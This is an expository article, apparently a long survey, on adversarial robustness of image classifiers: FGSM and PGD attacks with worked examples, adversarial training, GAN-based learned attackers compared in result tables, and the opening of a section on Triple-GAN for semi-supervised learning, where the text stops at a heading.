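# Adversarial games for robust classification: classifiers trained against generators and critics, and their relation to Triple-GAN

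## What does a GAN have in common with training a robust classifier?

An image classifier, today nearly always a neural network, assigns a label to a picture. Networks that do this very well on ordinary pictures can fail on pictures that someone has deliberately altered slightly. Such a picture is called an adversarial example, and a classifier is robust to the extent that it still labels it correctly. One family of methods for making classifiers robust borrows its structure from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce artificial images by training two networks against each other. These methods all treat training as a game, but they use the second network for different purposes.

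The weakness is older than deep learning. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces early instances to 1988 and to work on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently showed how to find adversarial examples for neural networks by following gradients. NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. A black-box attacker can also build a substitute model and attack that, because the resulting adversarial examples often work on the original model too.

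Any study of robustness also needs a perturbation budget, a cap on how far the attacker may change the input. The usual measure is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel. The budget has to be small because an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They used 0.3 for MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 8 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes with values from 0 to 255. On MNIST's scale the CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, about 0.03, which is roughly a tenth of the MNIST budget. The 8/255 budget is still in use. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the public leaderboard at that budget, and *Auto-ART* (2026) credits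 Mądry and colleagues with setting it.

### One step of an attack, with numbers

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack in common use, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the classifier's weights, $L$ the training loss and $\varepsilon$ the budget. Ordinary training computes how the loss changes with the weights, whereas FGSM keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each pixel. It then moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss.

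A classifier with four inputs is enough to illustrate this. Let its weights be $w = (2, -1, 3, -2)$. The classifier computes the score $w \cdot x$ and predicts $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The logistic function turns the score into a probability. The input $x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7)$, whose true label is $+1$, has a score of $1.2 - 0.4 + 1.5 - 1.4 = 0.9$. This gives the correct label a probability of 0.71 and a loss of $\log(1 + e^{-0.9}) = 0.34$.

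The gradient of that loss with respect to the input is $-0.29\,w$, or about $(-0.58, 0.29, -0.87, 0.58)$. Its signs are $(-, +, -, +)$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.15$ the attacked input is $(0.45, 0.55, 0.35, 0.85)$. The new score is $0.90 - 0.55 + 1.05 - 1.70 = -0.3$. The predicted label flips, the probability of the right answer drops to 0.43, and the loss rises to 0.85.

The score fell by 1.2, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.15 \times 8$. FGSM is exact for a linear classifier because no other perturbation within the budget does more damage. Images are easy targets because this sum grows with the number of pixels, and an MNIST digit has 784. If the weights had the same average size as here and the clean score were again 0.9, a change of less than 0.001 per pixel would lower the score by the same 1.2. That change is smaller than one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit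 image. Random noise of the same size would do very little, because its effects on the score mostly cancel. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM with a budget of 0.25 to a logistic classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

A deep network is only roughly linear around a given input, so a single long step may miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

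$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the budget back to its edge. The search usually starts from a random point inside the allowed region. On the four-input classifier, PGD run for enough steps ends at the same point as FGSM, but on deep networks it finds points with higher loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD is close to the strongest attack possible using gradients alone, though they offered the general claim as a conjecture. Both attacks are still in common use. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports results under FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and AutoAttack,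 a newer ensemble of attacks.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimax problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner problem, the attacker picks the perturbation $\delta$ that increases the loss most for each image. In the outer problem, the trainer picks the weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses. In practice, each round of training draws a new batch of images, runs PGD on each image against the current weights, and then updates the weights on the attacked images with their original labels.

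The update treats the perturbations as fixed, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth losses when the inner search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on their observation that the loss on perturbed inputs still fell steadily during training.

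For the four-input classifier the inner problem needs no search, because the worst case always lowers the margin by $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training then amounts to minimising the average of

$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,(w \cdot x)}\big)$$

Ordinary training would score the example input at a margin of 0.9, but adversarial training scores it at $-0.3$. The classifier can improve by raising its margin on the data or by relying less on large weights spread over many inputs.

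If the inner maximum is exact and the loss is small for an image, no perturbation within the budget can fool the classifier on that image. But PGD may not find the worst perturbation, so the loss it reaches is only a lower bound on the true maximum. A classifier can therefore look robust because the attack is poor, a failure known as gradient masking.

The attack used during training strongly affects how robust the classifier becomes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM-attacked digits and cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large perturbation budgets, networks trained this way overfit to FGSM's narrow range of perturbations and have no robustness to PGD. Their own CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven-step PGD, classified 56.1% of test images correctly under white-box FGSM and 45.8% under white-box PGD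 with 20 steps. When the attacker had to compute seven-step PGD perturbations on a separately trained copy, accuracy was 64.2%. On clean images it was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. NIST still lists adversarial training among the three kinds of defence that have held up, but notes that it reduces clean accuracy and requires extra computation to run an attack at every step.

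### The GAN game

A GAN also has two sides, but it starts from a different problem: how to produce new samples that look like a given set of data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set a generator $G$ against a discriminator $D$. The generator turns random noise $z$ into an artificial image. The discriminator receives an image and puts out the probability that it came from the real data. Their shared value function is

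$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $p$ is the distribution of real data. The value is high when the discriminator tells the two sources apart, so the discriminator's updates push it up and the generator's push it down.

The best discriminator against a fixed generator has a simple form. Write $p_g$ for the distribution of the generator's output. At any one image $x$, the discriminator's choice affects only the quantity $p(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x))$, and elementary calculus puts the maximum at

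$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Substituting this back leaves a function of the generator alone, equal to $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p$ and $p_g$. That divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is never negative and is zero only when they coincide. The optimum is therefore $p_g = p$, where the discriminator outputs ½ for every image.

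Suppose real pictures come in two kinds, equally common, and the generator produces the first kind 90% of the time. The best discriminator outputs $0.5/1.4 = 0.36$ for the first kind and $0.5/0.6 = 0.83$ for the second. The value of the game is then about $-1.18$, above the minimum of $-\log 4 \approx -1.39$. The generator can lower this value only by producing the second kind more often.

This argument allows $D$ to be any function and adjusts $p_g$ directly. Real training adjusts the weights of two finite networks, usually alternating one step each, and in the published version of the paper Goodfellow and colleagues concede that for this reason "the proofs do not apply". Whether the alternating steps converge is a separate problem that is hard to solve.

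### The two games side by side

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, describes GAN training as a game rather than an optimisation problem because each player's loss depends on both players' parameters, but each player can change only its own. This description fits adversarial training equally well, with perturbations in place of one player's parameters.

| | GAN | Adversarial training |
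|---|---|---|
| Minimising player | Generator | Classifier |
| Maximising player | Discriminator | Attack |
| Starting point for the artificial input | Random noise | A real image and its label |
| What guides its construction | Gradients through the discriminator | Gradients through the classifier |
| Limit on the result | No fixed limit; the discriminator penalises unrealistic images | The perturbation budget |
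| How each artificial input arises | One pass through a network with shared weights | A fresh search for each image |
| Ideal outcome | The discriminator can do no better than guess | No allowed perturbation changes the label |
| Kept after training | Generator | Classifier |

In both GANs and robust training, the network worth keeping is the one that minimises the objective, and the maximising side gives it something hard to train against. The two differ in which side makes the artificial inputs. In a GAN the minimising side makes them, and training succeeds when they fool the discriminator, whereas robust training succeeds when the classifier correctly labels the inputs that the maximising side makes. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, describe the discriminator of an ordinary GAN as a helper that one can discard after training.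 Their defence method instead keeps the network in the discriminator's role, because that network is the classifier.

The row on fresh search and shared weights matters most for what follows. PGD solves a new optimisation problem for every image, while a generator uses the same weights for all images and produces each perturbation in a single pass. If the generator respects the same budget, the average loss it causes can never exceed that of a perfect per-image search, because the search could have chosen any perturbation the generator produces. The generator's average loss may be much lower. On the four-input classifier, a generator that ignores its input and always produces the pattern $(-, +, -, +)$ raises the loss as much as possible on every example with label $+1$ but lowers it on those with label $-1$. To do better, it has to see the image or the label. Wang and Yu accept the restriction,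 arguing that an attacker who cannot tailor each perturbation to the classifier's weights is more like a black-box attacker.

### Two meanings of "adversarial", and three jobs for a second network

The word "adversarial" caused confusion early on because it describes how two networks train in a GAN, but an input that makes a classifier fail in the phrase "adversarial example". In the published GAN paper, Goodfellow and colleagues devote a paragraph to distinguishing GANs from adversarial examples, which they describe mainly as a tool for analysing how networks behave. A generated image need not fool any classifier, and an adversarial image may look identical to the original photograph. In *Rob-GAN*, Liu and Hsieh (2018) distinguish the two by calling generated images "fake" and reserving "adversarial" for real images with a small perturbation added.

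The two have one thing in common: a GAN's discriminator is also a classifier, with the labels "real" and "generated", so it too has adversarial examples. "Generative Adversarial Nets" already raised the concern that GAN training might be inefficient, because a network can confidently recognise a class in an image that has none of the features a person would look for.

A second network can help train a robust classifier by judging whether an attacked image still looks natural, supplying additional training images, or carrying out the attack itself. In *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, Matyasko and Chau (2018) use it as a judge. A fixed algorithm attacks the classifier, and a critic, which is a discriminator that tells natural images from attacked ones, penalises the classifier whenever its adversarial examples look unnatural for the class they imitate. Liu and Hsieh use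 a generator to supply extra images while PGD attacks the real ones. Their method becomes plain adversarial training if the generator is removed and a plain GAN if the attack is removed.

*Triple Generative Adversarial Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) combines a generator, a classifier and a discriminator that evaluates image-label pairs. Its aim was to learn from few labels rather than to resist attacks. *A Three-Player GAN* (Vandenhende, De Brabandere and colleagues, 2019) trains the generator to make whole images that are both realistic and hard to classify, so the generator both supplies data and attacks the classifier. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) does not change the classifier's training. At test time, it replaces each incoming image with a close match that a generator can produce.

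The most direct borrowing from GANs uses the generator only to attack the classifier. *Generative Adversarial Trainer* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2017) gives the generator the classifier's gradient for each image, and the generator outputs a perturbation, whereas Wang and Yu's generator can work from the image alone.

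## Can a trained generator replace the hand-written attack?

PGD training is slow because it runs a new search for every image. In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) timed one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set at 107 seconds for ordinary training and 1,311 seconds for PGD training. A generator would avoid that search and might also learn attack patterns that work on many images. Training one is difficult because the classifier keeps changing while the generator learns to attack it.

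### Reading the classifier's gradient

Lee and colleagues gave their generator the same kind of information that FGSM uses. Write $F_y(x)$ for the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label $y$. The generator receives the gradient $\Delta = \partial F_y(x)/\partial x$, an array the size of the image, and puts out a perturbation $G(\Delta)$. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry. The generator is a convolutional network with eight layers, so it can learn a different rule and can take neighbouring pixels into account. It minimises

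$$L_G = F_y(x + G(\Delta)) + c\,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2$$

The first term falls as the classifier loses confidence in the right answer, and the second puts a price on the size of the perturbation. The constant $c$ needs careful tuning. If it is too low the perturbations become huge, and if it is too high they vanish. The classifier minimises

$$L_F = \tfrac12 J(x) + \tfrac12 J(x + G(\Delta)), \qquad J(x) = -\log F_y(x)$$

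so clean and attacked images count equally. In each round the generator takes one gradient step on one batch, and then the classifier takes one step on another. Training the generator to completion in every round would be slow and, on a limited dataset, would make it overfit.

Large perturbations are penalized but not capped, so their size varies from image to image. Lee and colleagues regard this as an advantage over fast gradient methods, which change every image by the same amount regardless of how easily the classifier can be fooled on it. The drawback is that training has no fixed $\varepsilon$, so it is hard to say which perturbations the classifier should be robust to.

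Their clearest result is on clean images. Averaged over 50 runs, the accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 classifier rose from 77.48% to 80.33%, compared with at most 78.12% for training on fast-gradient examples and 78.49% for dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy rose from 44.32% to 50.44%. PGD training usually lowers clean accuracy, so these perturbations probably acted mostly as a regulariser. The classifier had plenty of room for one because the baseline used no dropout, weight decay or batch normalisation.

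The evidence for robustness is weaker. Lee and colleagues attacked their classifier only with a one-step gradient method, both directly and through a separately trained network. It did better than a classifier trained on fast-gradient examples, but they did not test an iterated attack. This matters because their generator is itself a one-step attack, and according to *Plug-And-Pipeline*, a paper on single-step adversarial training, models trained on one-step attacks "merely appear to be robust" because of masked gradients. Their method also took three to four times as long as training with the fast gradient method.

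### One objective, and a generator that sees only the image

Wang and Yu objected to this design because the generator's input depends on the classifier's weights, which complicates the updates, and because the two networks optimise related but different objectives. The slope of the classifier's loss, $-\log F_y$, with respect to the probability $F_y$ has size $1/F_y$, whereas the generator's first term has a slope of 1 everywhere. At a probability of 0.9 the two slopes are nearly equal. At 0.01 the classifier's loss is 100 times steeper, so the images that dominate the classifier's updates may hardly affect the generator's.

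Wang and Yu's networks share one objective, which the classifier (weights $\theta$) minimises and the generator (weights $\phi$) maximises:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \sum_i L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_i L(\theta, x_i + \varepsilon\, G_\phi(x_i), y_i)$$

$\lambda$ is set to 1. The generator's last layer bounds every output between $-1$ and $1$, so multiplying by $\varepsilon$ keeps the perturbation within the budget. The objective is the minimax problem of adversarial training, with one shared network replacing the per-image search and an added term for clean images.

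They compared three kinds of training and attacked each classifier with FGSM and ten-step PGD. For black-box attacks, they trained a second copy of each classifier from a different random start and attacked the original with adversarial examples computed on the copy. The attack budgets, for pixel values from 0 to 1, are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.05 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 8/256 for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

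| Data and classifier | Trained against | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD via ordinary copy | PGD via PGD-trained copy | PGD via generator-trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | nothing | 99.40 | 23.70 | 0.00 | 3.41 | 86.10 | 91.36 |
| MNIST | PGD | 98.70 | 95.46 | 92.92 | 96.18 | 95.01 | 96.48 |
| MNIST | generator | 99.32 | 94.66 | 87.09 | 96.19 | 95.24 | 95.78 |
| SVHN | generator | 96.34 | 91.51 | 37.97 | 88.04 | 57.52 | 81.68 |
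| CIFAR-10, ResNet | nothing | 91.59 | 57.31 | 1.32 | 22.88 | 75.06 | 55.34 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | PGD | 75.30 | 47.63 | 41.16 | 74.23 | 55.72 | 73.09 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | generator | 91.08 | 72.81 | 44.28 | 79.48 | 74.04 | 66.74 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | nothing | 94.69 | 62.36 | 1.08 | 9.14 | 82.82 | 45.16 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | PGD | 83.50 | 67.92 | 60.15 | 82.96 | 68.82 | 78.59 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | generator | 91.32 | 73.77 | 49.55 | 81.65 | 76.00 | 62.71 |

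Wang and Yu also transferred FGSM examples, but in none of these rows did they produce the lowest black-box accuracy.

On MNIST, training against the generator gives most of the robustness of PGD training, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On SVHN, Wang and Yu report that PGD training was more accurate than generator training under PGD attack but less accurate on clean images and under FGSM.

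Wang and Yu's text doesn't match their table on CIFAR-10. They write that the PGD-trained classifier is the most accurate under PGD, but for the ordinary-width ResNet the table gives 44.28% for generator training and 41.16% for PGD training. The claim holds for the wide ResNet, where PGD training leads by more than ten points. The wide network is probably the better guide, because the narrower PGD-trained classifier gets only 75.30% of clean images right, against 87.3% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Wang and Yu suggest that the narrower network's limited capacity makes it hard to fit both clean and PGD-attacked images.

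The 44.28% result also did not hold in a separate set of training runs, in which Wang and Yu used several different generators. The classifier trained against the same 64-filter design scored only 33.38% under PGD, compared with 35.16% for a generator that saw only random noise and 37.70% for one that saw only the label. They concluded that step sizes and the number of updates matter more than the generator's architecture.

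Whether generator training is the better black-box defence also depends on the classifier. On the ordinary ResNet, accuracy under the worst transferred attack was 66.74% after generator training and 55.72% after PGD training. On the wide ResNet, PGD training did better, with 68.82% against 62.71%. Wang and Yu also tried the much simpler method of training on a fixed set of attacked images, computed in advance on an undefended classifier. On the ordinary ResNet, this gave 67.41% accuracy under the worst transferred attack, slightly more than generator training, but only 11.35% under white-box PGD. Adapting the attack during training therefore helped mainly against white-box attacks.

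### Three attackers compared

Jiang and colleagues varied the generator's input. They describe the generator as a learned optimiser because a network can learn its own procedure for solving the inner maximisation, whereas PGD's is designed by hand. Their naive attacker receives only the image, like Wang and Yu's. The gradient attacker also receives the gradient of the loss at that image. The two-step attacker applies the gradient attacker twice with the same weights, recomputing the gradient in between, much as PGD would.

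These are their results on CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet and a budget of 0.031, in per cent except for the last column.

| Trained against | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30 | 47.04 | – | 1,311 |
| Naive attacker | 94.53 | 0.01 | – | 294 |
| Gradient attacker | 85.84 | 51.17 | 47.72 | 618 |
| Two-step attacker | 85.35 | 54.32 | 52.12 | 805 |

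The naive attacker takes the least time to train by a wide margin but does nothing for robustness against PGD. The other two beat PGD training while cutting the time per epoch by roughly half and two fifths. For CIFAR-10, however, Jiang and colleagues took the accuracy of PGD training from earlier published work rather than training that classifier themselves. Their CIFAR-100 comparison is cleaner because they trained all the classifiers. Under 100-step PGD, the PGD-trained classifier reached 22.06%, the gradient version 26.69% and the two-step version 29.75%. Their clean accuracies were within two points of each other.

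Jiang and colleagues checked a published list of symptoms to see whether these gains came from gradient masking, and found none. More PGD steps lowered accuracy, transferred attacks did less damage than white-box ones, and a large enough perturbation budget reduced accuracy to zero. Accuracy stayed above 82% when they tried 100,000 random perturbations on each CIFAR-10 test image, so random search was not finding weaknesses that the gradient attacks had missed. They also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the gap between the scores of the right class and a wrong one. Accuracy under this attack was 53.5% and 57.07%, slightly higher than under 20-step PGD.

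A slimmer version of the gradient attacker shrinks the image internally to save time. The classifier trained against it reached 53.02% accuracy under 20-step PGD, better than with the full-size attacker, but only 42.72% under Carlini–Wagner, so testing with PGD alone would have made the slim version look like an improvement. Jiang and colleagues had already found the slim version unstable in training.

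### Why did the image-only generator fail in one paper and seem to work in the other?

Both papers trained an image-only generator on CIFAR-10 at nearly the same budget. One classifier had 0.01% accuracy under PGD and the other had 44.28%. Differences in the PGD attack, which ran for 20 steps in one case and ten in the other, are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Transferred attacks also suggest that the classifiers differ in robustness. Jiang and colleagues' classifier, trained against a slim naive attacker, had 25.95% accuracy on ten-step PGD examples transferred from an undefended network. Wang and Yu's generator-trained classifier had 79.48% accuracy in a similar test.

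Image-only generators do very well against a fixed classifier, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that they lack the capacity to encode the classifier's weaknesses in their weights. Wang and Yu trained their 64-filter generator against a fixed, undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and reduced its accuracy from 91.59% to 6.08%, not far from the 1.32% that PGD left. A generator that received only the label, and so could produce only ten perturbations, still reduced accuracy to 11.17%.

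AdvGAN (Xiao et al., 2018) had already used this fixed setting, training a generator to fool a classifier whose weights do not change. A separate discriminator, which plays no part in classification, penalises attacked images that look different from real ones. Baytaş and Deb (2021), in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, trained AdvGAN against several CIFAR-10 classifiers. The attack reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 94.42% to 10.89%, about chance level for ten classes, but reduced a PGD-trained classifier's accuracy only from 87.25% to 84.98%.

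A generator that takes only the image as input falls behind when the classifier changes. The four-input classifier from earlier has weights $(2, -1, 3, -2)$, and the perturbation pattern $(-, +, -, +)$ with a budget of 0.15 lowers the score of an input labelled $+1$ by 1.2. Suppose a training update changes the second weight from $-1$ to $1$. The old pattern now lowers the score by only 0.9, but the generator will keep producing it until its own weights are updated enough to correct it. A generator that also takes the gradient as input receives the changed sign immediately. Even if it has only learned to follow the gradient's signs, its perturbation lowers the score by 1.2 again with no further training.

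The update schedule may decide whether an image-only generator can keep up with the classifier. Wang and Yu found that the classifier tended to overpower the generator when both were updated simultaneously, so they gave the generator several gradient steps for each classifier step and added a penalty to stabilize training. Jiang and colleagues' basic procedure updates each network once per batch, and they report that the attacker becomes severely unstable without gradient information. Their naive classifier's clean accuracy of 94.53% is about what ordinary training gives, as one would expect if the attacks were weak. The role of the schedule is still an inference, because neither group ran its image-only generator on the other's schedule. Hamm and Mehra, who also trained an attack network, mainly studied the order in which the two players move.

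Even a generator that keeps up with the classifier is more limited than a per-image search, and Wang and Yu's follow-up attacks show how this leaves the classifier vulnerable. They froze their generator-trained CIFAR-10 classifier and trained a new 64-filter generator against it, which reduced its accuracy from 91.08% to 53.68%. The same attack reduced the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy only from 75.30% to 71.26%. PGD training therefore protected better against a new generator than training against a generator did, which weakens the case for using a generator in training.

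Gradient masking may also account for part of the 44.28%. The generator-trained ResNet scores 72.81% under one-step FGSM, so it drops more than 28 points when the attack goes from one step to ten. The PGD-trained network drops about six. With a drop as large as the ResNet's, ten steps may be too few to measure robustness, and Wang and Yu did not report a longer attack. There is some evidence against heavy masking, since their white-box attacks did more damage than their transferred ones, and heavily masked gradients would tend to reverse that order.

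Baytaş and Deb ran the longer attacks on their own classifier, which they trained in a similar way. Their generator receives only random noise, not an image or gradient. It learns to increase the optimal transport distance between the classifier's internal representations of clean and attacked images (the least total distance needed to move one set of points onto the other). The classifier learns to label attacked images correctly and keep that distance small. These are their CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, at a budget of 8/255.

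| Attack | Noise generator | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.17 | 87.25 |
| FGSM | 79.99 | 62.64 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.02 | 49.67 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 65.24 | 47.33 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 57.50 | 45.91 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 48.62 | 45.29 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 20 steps | 41.21 | 46.99 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps | 27.54 | 46.54 |

The generator method leads by 19 points at seven steps and by three at 100, but trails by 19 under the longest Carlini–Wagner attack. The PGD-trained classifier's accuracy barely changes after about ten steps. Baytaş and Deb describe their method's robustness as comparable with that of gradient-based methods, which is hard to reconcile with the last row. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, their method did outperform standard PGD training under every gradient attack they ran, with 38.25% accuracy against 22.87% on CIFAR-100 under the longest Carlini–Wagner attack.

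Given that example, a three-point lead under ten-step PGD is weak evidence that Wang and Yu's generator can match PGD. The results on transferred attacks show that their classifier learned some robustness, but it is unknown how much of its white-box accuracy it would keep under a longer search. None of these papers used AutoAttack.

### Learning the update rule

If the generator's weakness is its lack of gradients, one option is to keep the gradient search and learn only how to take each step. In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, Xiong and Hsieh (2020) first gave evidence that PGD could be improved. On MNIST, they used an automatic search to choose PGD's step size during training, which raised robust accuracy under ordinary PGD from 87.33% to 88.71%. The automatic search was too slow for regular use, so they trained a small recurrent network to replace it.

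The network handles each pixel separately and uses the same weights for all of them. For every pixel it keeps a hidden state $h_t$ of ten numbers, which carries information from earlier steps. Given the current gradient $g_t$ at that pixel, it computes

$$\delta_t = \tanh(V h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = \tanh(U g_t + W h_t)$$

and adds $\delta_t$ to the pixel, moving the result back into the budget if necessary. With ten numbers in $V$, ten in $U$ and 100 in $W$, the whole attacker has 120 parameters. Xiong and Hsieh left out the constant terms such a network normally has, because these would keep pushing the pixel even after the gradient had shrunk to nothing. The network trains alongside the classifier to maximise the loss over ten steps, with later steps counting for more.

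The learned rule gives small but consistent gains. Xiong and Hsieh scored each classifier by its lowest accuracy over five attacks. On CIFAR-10, training with the learned rule instead of PGD raised this score from 40.75% to 42.89% for VGG-16 and from 45.13% to 45.98% for a wide ResNet. The learned rule also improved TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean and robust errors, from 52.68% to 54.11% on the wide ResNet.

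The learned rule is a slightly stronger attack than PGD for the same number of steps, but it doesn't take less computation, as was originally hoped. Ten of its steps reduced the accuracy of the PGD-trained VGG-16 to 41.07%, compared with 42.32% after ten PGD steps and 40.75% after a hundred. Each learned step still needs a gradient from the classifier, and the attacker must be trained too, so an epoch takes about twice as long as with PGD.

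Xiong and Hsieh also retested the main competing method, which Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*. It trains a convolutional generator that takes the image, its gradient and random noise as input and is applied repeatedly, with a reward for varied perturbations. Jang, Zhao and colleagues reported better robustness than earlier methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Using their published code and recommended settings, Xiong and Hsieh got 34.27% for VGG-16 and 44.19% for the wide ResNet, both below plain PGD training, so access to gradients is evidently not enough. The generator has about 500,000 parameters, and an epoch took more than seven times as long as with the 120-parameter rule. Xiong and Hsieh blame the size of convolutional generators, which they think makes an already difficult minimax problem harder. However, Jiang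 and colleagues' gradient attacker is also convolutional, and it did beat the PGD figures it was compared with.

### Learned attackers in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training still uses PGD. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes adversarial training as the dominant framework for defence and PGD as a canonical way to solve the attacker's problem. In November 2026, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still called PGD the standard reference attack for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) applies PGD beyond images, using it to generate the perturbations on which malware detectors train.

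Much of the later work has changed the training around the attack. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) reviews many methods that grew out of PGD training. Some give more weight to examples near the boundary between classes. Others use a normally trained model's outputs on clean images to limit the loss of clean accuracy.

Some robust training methods still use a second network, but more as a helper than an attacker. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* trains a generator whose noise is meant to lower the classifier's error under several types of attack. *AdaGAT* (2025) trains a guide network alongside the classifier being made robust.

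Learned attackers are also still used against classifiers whose weights are frozen, as in AdvGAN. *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (2026) uses AT-GAN, which copies a generator already trained to make realistic samples and retrains the copy until its samples fool the classifier.

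## How does Triple-GAN work, and why does it have three players?

Images are easy to collect but laborious to label, so semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Li and colleagues designed Triple-GAN for this setting, and they also wanted a generator that could produce an image of any chosen class. They did not aim for robustness to attack, and they report no accuracy under attack. Triple-GAN is useful to work on robustness for its structure, which separates the network that assigns labels from the network that distinguishes real data from fake.

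### One network with two jobs

Earlier semi-supervised GANs used a single network as both classifier and discriminator. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) added an output for generated images to a classifier with $K$ classes. The network learns to put labelled images in their own class, unlabelled images in any of the $K$ real classes, and generated images in class $K+1$.

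"Improved Techniques for Training GANs" reports two ways of training the generator. Feature matching trains it to match the average activations that real images produce in one of the discriminator's layers. This gave a good classifier but poor images. Minibatch discrimination lets the discriminator compare the images in a batch, so it can detect when the generator keeps producing similar ones. People could tell the resulting MNIST digits from real ones only 52.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the method did "not work at all" for semi-supervised learning.

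Li and colleagues blamed the discriminator's double role, arguing that one network cannot be optimal both at detecting generated images and at classifying images. If the generator is perfect, the best discriminator outputs ½ for every image, so it treats a generated 3 as fake with probability ½. A good classifier should confidently label the same image "3". They also argued that the conflict remains with an imperfect generator wherever its images overlap with real ones.

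The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a network with $K+1$ outputs can represent both judgements. For example, it can assign probability 0.5 to "generated", 0.5 to "3" and 0 to the other digits, which makes the image equally likely to be real or generated, but certain to be a 3 if it is real. Salimans and colleagues had already shown that, for a network of unlimited capacity, the same outputs minimise both the supervised loss and the GAN loss. *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020) proves that, for a fixed generator, the optimal discriminator also classifies all the labelled data correctly.

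*Triple Generative Adversarial Networks* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2019), the longer journal version, restates the conflict for CatGAN, an earlier method with no extra output. CatGAN's discriminator marks an image as fake by spreading its probability evenly over the real classes, which looks incompatible with a confident label. However, CatGAN's objective rewards certainty on real images and uncertainty on generated ones equally. If the two kinds of image have the same distribution, these terms cancel and only the supervised loss is left. Any conflict must therefore come from limited capacity or from training that has not reached the optimum, not from the objectives themselves.

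Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) reached a different diagnosis in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*. They proved that a perfect generator neither harms nor helps a $K+1$ classifier. For any classifier that is optimal on the labelled data alone, however badly it does on new images, some optimal solution of the $K+1$ objective makes the same label predictions and adds a probability of ½ for "generated". In that solution, the unlabelled data have contributed nothing to the label predictions.

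Dai and colleagues made the generator worse on purpose, so that it produces images that fall in the gaps between classes and the classifier learns to put its boundaries there. Li and colleagues instead kept the goal of a perfect generator, moved the classifier into a separate network, and had the generator produce labeled images.

### Three kinds of image-label pair

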